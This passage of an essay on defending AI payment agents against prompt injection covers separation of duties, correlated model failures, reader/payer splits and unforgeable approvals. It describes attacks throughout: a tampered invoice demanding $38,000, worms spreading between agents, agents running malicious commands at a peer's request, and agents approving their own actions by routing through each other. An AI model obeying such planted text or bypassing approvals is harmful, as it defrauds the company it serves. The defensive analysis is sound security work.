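1. Ask each outside service what became of any unfinished requests.
2. Withdraw permissions that the agent passed on to other agents.
3. Delete whatever the agent saved after it first read the attacker's text, or return its memory to an earlier copy.
4. Fix the weakness, then run the full test with the new attack and reworded versions of it.
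5. Give permissions back one at a time, starting with those that could do the least harm.

The memory may contain the attacker's text, but owners will be tempted to skip the third step because the memory may also hold weeks of useful notes.

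## Can duties be separated among agents that share weaknesses?

Under separation of duties, a hijacked agent can do little harm even if it keeps passing its nightly test, because it can't complete a payment alone. Companies apply the rule to each payment separately, so an employee may enter some payments and approve others, as long as two people handle each one.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed the idea among their principles for protecting information, under the name "separation of privilege". Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) quotes their reasoning that a lock with two keys is stronger because, once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built the rule into a model of how businesses keep their accounts correct.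 In it, staff can change the accounts only through approved programs, and the company decides who may run which program so that nobody can carry out every step of a transaction.

Two people are hard to corrupt at once, because a thief who has bribed the clerk still has to approach a manager, who may call the police. But if two agents read the same invoice, an attacker can reach both with one piece of planted text, at no extra risk.

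### How much a second agent helps

Let p be the chance that an attack fools one agent, and assume it is the same for both. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then:

chance that the attack fools both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² term is the probability that the attack would fool both agents if they failed independently. The rest is how much more often they fail together than that. This excess can't be larger than p × (1 − p), because the attack can't fool both agents more often than it fools one, and r is the fraction of this maximum that occurs.

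The table takes p as 2% and adds the access that an owner could grant while tolerating an average loss of $1,000 per campaign.

| r | Chance that the attack fools both | Access the owner could grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | $2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | about $420,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | about $98,000 |
| 1 (copies) | 2% | $50,000 |

Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit. At r = 0.1, joint failures are about six times as common as independence predicts. When p is small, an attack that fools the other agent also fools the approver with probability roughly r. So at r = 0.5 a second agent only about halves the risk, and making both agents more resistant doesn't change that ratio much.

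It is tempting to assume that two agents fail independently because this greatly reduces the testing needed. About 150 scenarios without a failure support a limit of 2% on one agent's failure rate, so an owner could test each agent this way and multiply the limits to get 0.04%. Confirming 0.04% directly would take about 7,500 scenarios in which the tester attacks both agents together. After 300 such scenarios with no joint failure, the owner can claim a limit of only 1%, which allows access worth $100,000 instead of the $2.5 million that 0.04% would allow.

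### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Software engineers made the same assumption of independence in "N-version programming", where several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers hadn't copied one another, but people with similar training tend to misread the same requirement, and some inputs are hard for everyone.

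Language models have a similar problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. (This figure isn't r, which depends on how often two models fail on the same question, whatever answers they give.)

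The most relevant evidence on r itself comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which measured how often models that approve agents' actions miss the same harmful ones. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which an approver should block. Two Anthropic models each missed 10.5% of those 560. If they had failed independently, their misses would have overlapped on 1.1% of the 560. They overlapped on 5.2%, which gives an r of about 0.43.

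Pairing models from different vendors didn't restore independence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model, r was 0.50 if a request for human review counts as a miss and 0.27 if it counts as a catch. For the DeepSeek model paired with each of three Anthropic models, r was between 0.33 and 0.44.

Yang also tried a list of 174 rules in ordinary code, which look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the Anthropic models, almost exactly the share expected if their errors were independent. Adding the rules to a group of three models caught between one and a half and four times as many of the harmful actions the group had missed as adding a fourth model did. But independent errors don't make the rules reliable everywhere, since they missed 53% of the harmful actions on cloud-computing tasks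 and others they didn't cover well.

These values of r may not carry over to payment agents. Yang measured them on models that missed about a tenth of the cases, and nobody knows whether r stays the same when p is 2%. Between 32% and 62% of the correlation, depending on the method, may exist because some actions are hard to judge.

Yang also didn't include an attacker who adapts. *Schneider on Security* notes that backup computers in separate places tend to break down independently, but an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. An attacker who knows that two models must agree will look for text that fools both, and the benchmarks of transferred attacks show that such text exists. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards against jailbreaks and found that the correlation between them didn't predict how an attacker would fare against all of them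 together. An owner should therefore treat an r measured without an attacker as optimistic.

### Having vendors check each other

Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which they compare to relying on colleagues to notice when someone in the office has turned against the organization.

The best evidence for their proposal comes from *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026), which tested attacks on teams of three agents: a planner, an executor that carries out the plan and a critic that checks it. The attacker's text reached the planner disguised as ordinary tool output. When GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B filled all three roles, this text changed the plans substantially, yet the critic approved at least 95% of the altered plans. Checks that relied on the same model detected none of the changes, but comparing the plan with one from a different model revealed them.

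The result is weaker than it looks, because a changed plan isn't always a harmful one and both models are old. A critic that shares the planner's model isn't always blind either. With GPT-5 in all three parts, the critic flagged 68% of the attacked plans. (Wang counts these as successful attacks, since the critic confirmed that the plan had drifted. For an owner who wants the critic to stop the payment, they are the good outcomes.)

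Results from code writing also suggest a partial benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) had twelve models write programs and combined them by majority vote. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

The way the models' answers are combined also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Separation of duties requires every party to agree, so a single approver that spots fraud can stop a payment. However, a single mistaken approver can also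 stop a genuine payment, and with 15 approvers that would happen often.

Martin and Mercer's proposal is worth adopting as an extra check, and a model from another vendor is probably a better choice than a second copy. But neither choice justifies multiplying the two models' scores. Instead, the owner should run the same attacks against both models and use the number of scenarios in which both fail.

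*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that this figure, like the agents' own scores, expires when either model changes. Owners may not know when that happens. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgments, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was an entry in the record of each reply. An owner who doesn't keep such records could believe that two models had checked a payment when the same model had checked it twice.

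### What the approver reads

How two agents are connected can matter more than who made them. Suppose a printing firm bills a company for $4,000, and an attacker alters the invoice on its way. The attacker adds text claiming that the printer has changed banks, that $38,000 is now due and that the finance director has agreed. One agent reads the invoice and enters the payment, and another has to approve it.

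If the approver also reads the invoice, the attacker's text has a chance to fool each agent, and the formula applies. If the approver reads the other agent's explanation instead, the protection may be weaker still, because a hijacked agent can pass the attack on in its own words. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models with access to a computer's command line would run a malicious command at another agent's request. Every model did, and the request didn't need any planted instructions or special wording.

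An attack can also spread through a group of agents. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection experiment, in which one hijacked agent infected others through ordinary messages. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the hijacked agent first writes the attack into a file that it loads at the start of every session. It then contacts other agents and guides each one through adopting the same text, retrying if the first attempt fails.

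*Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet and stronger Claude models tend to refuse to pass on text that tells them to spread it, and treat such text as harmful even without a warning. That helps against worms, but an attacker can still succeed without spreading any text if the approving agent accepts a payment that looks plausible.

The approver is safest if it never sees the invoice or the other agent's explanation. It could receive only the payment record, the original purchase order for $4,000 and the bank account the company has on file for the printer. The payment matches neither the amount on the order nor the account on file, so the approver refuses it. The attacker's words could still reach the approver through a free-text field such as the payment reference, so the software should leave such fields out.

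Once the approver's job is this narrow, ordinary code can do most of it, such as comparing two account numbers. A language model is more useful when there is no purchase order to compare with, but that is also when an attacker has the most room to invent a story.

### One agent that reads and another that pays

Willison's "dual LLM" pattern (2023), which CaMeL later developed, divides the work differently, between a reader without tools and a second model that has the tools but never reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains how they cooperate. The reader finds, say, an account number in the invoice and stores it under a label. The payer, which has the tools, then tells the software to pay whatever account is stored under that label, without seeing the number.

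Here is how the altered invoice fares in each arrangement.

| What the planted text asks for | Two agents read the invoice and must agree | One agent reads and another pays |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customer list to a stranger | Succeeds if it fools an agent that can send email without approval | Fails, because the reader has no tools and the payer never sees the request |
| Pay $38,000 and not $4,000 | Succeeds if it fools both agents | Succeeds if it fools the reader |
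| Pay into the attacker's account | Succeeds if it fools both agents | Succeeds if it fools the reader |

Requiring agreement lowers p, the chance that the attack succeeds, by an amount that depends on r. Separating the reader from the payer mostly lowers L, the possible loss, because the attacker can no longer use the payer's tools and can only put a wrong value into a payment the company was going to make anyway. This benefit doesn't depend on r, so the reader and the payer can be copies of the same model.

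However, the split doesn't add a second check for wrong values. The payer can't notice that $38,000 is a strange price for printing, because it never sees the invoice and may not even see the amount. The company needs ordinary code to take the account number from its own records and to compare the amount with the purchase order. With both measures in place, the altered invoice also fails in the last two rows of the table.

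The value that crosses can also contain a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the reader drafts a reply to an email and also has access to private notes. Planted text in the email makes the reader quote the notes in its draft, and the plan then sends the draft without the attacker having to add a step.

### How much to let through

A payer that can't see anything the reader found can't change its plan in response, so later versions of the pattern let it see a little more. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows only limited types of value to pass from the reader to the payer, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. These values can't contain an instruction, though they can still be wrong.

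*Twin Agent* (2026) compresses what the payer receives, because attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long text. This is a reasonable engineering compromise, but it makes the barrier depend on the payer's susceptibility again, since somebody may find a short attack.

The version in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, is looser still. The reader summarises each untrusted text in its own words, and the agent with the tools reads the summary. The reader has standing instructions not to copy web addresses or anything that looks like a directive. But a reader hijacked by planted text may ignore those instructions, and the agent with the tools would then read a summary that the attacker had in effect written.

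Some companies say they use this pattern in their products. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* explains how the company, which sells software for managing employees' access, divides its own agents. Reader agents turn each access request into a choice from a fixed list where possible, and otherwise into a cleaned-up summary. Other agents then approve or refuse it. ConductorOne writes that even a fully compromised reader "has nowhere to go", but it gives no test results, and by its own description some summaries still reach the agents that decide. Even when a reader can pass on only a choice from the list, a hijacked reader could classify a stranger's request as routine.

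A stricter approach is a version of the low-water-mark rule. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) would allow an action only if everyone whose input influenced it has permission to order it. This rule would hold even if the attacker fooled every model in the company, so correlated failures don't matter. But a printing firm has no permission to order payments from its customer's bank account, so the rule, applied literally, would stop the genuine invoice along with the altered one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that it can block legitimate work.

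### Approvals that an agent can't forge or reuse

Both arrangements fail if a hijacked agent can get around the approval step. The simplest way is to swap roles. An agent that may not approve its own payments asks another agent to enter one, then approves it. The record shows two names, but the hijacked agent made both decisions. According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other."

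Companies let staff switch between entering and approving invoices because it is convenient and most clerks won't follow instructions written in a stranger's invoice. Fixed roles are safer for agents. *L3M* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, lets an agent give permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement it supports, the agent that builds a program can't run it, and the agent that runs the program can't alter it.

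Jing tested a design in which a planner proposes actions, a gate approves or refuses them, an executor carries them out and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules, not another language model. Across 313 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the full system. Much of the drop came from a sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach; without it, the rate was 30.8%. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

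Jing gave three language models standing instructions to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. They let through 78.1% of these operations. One of them treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

Earlier versions of Jing's gate had flaws that a payment system could easily share. One version approved a description of an action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, then replace it before it ran. Another let an agent use the same approval twice. Jing fixed these flaws by making each approval specific to the exact contents of the file and usable only once. An equivalent approval for the printer's invoice would name the account, the amount and the invoice number, and expire when the bank accepts the payment.

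Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) state in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval adds protection only if someone who has hijacked the agent can't produce it, and only if it specifies exactly what is being approved. They devised twelve attacks on approval steps, including decoy recipients and splitting a payment to stay below the amount that needs approval, and ran them against systems such as the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. They also examined ten software platforms that run agents, and by their reading none produces a record of approval that an outsider could verify. A company using one of those platforms would have to build that record into its payment system, where the agents can't change it.
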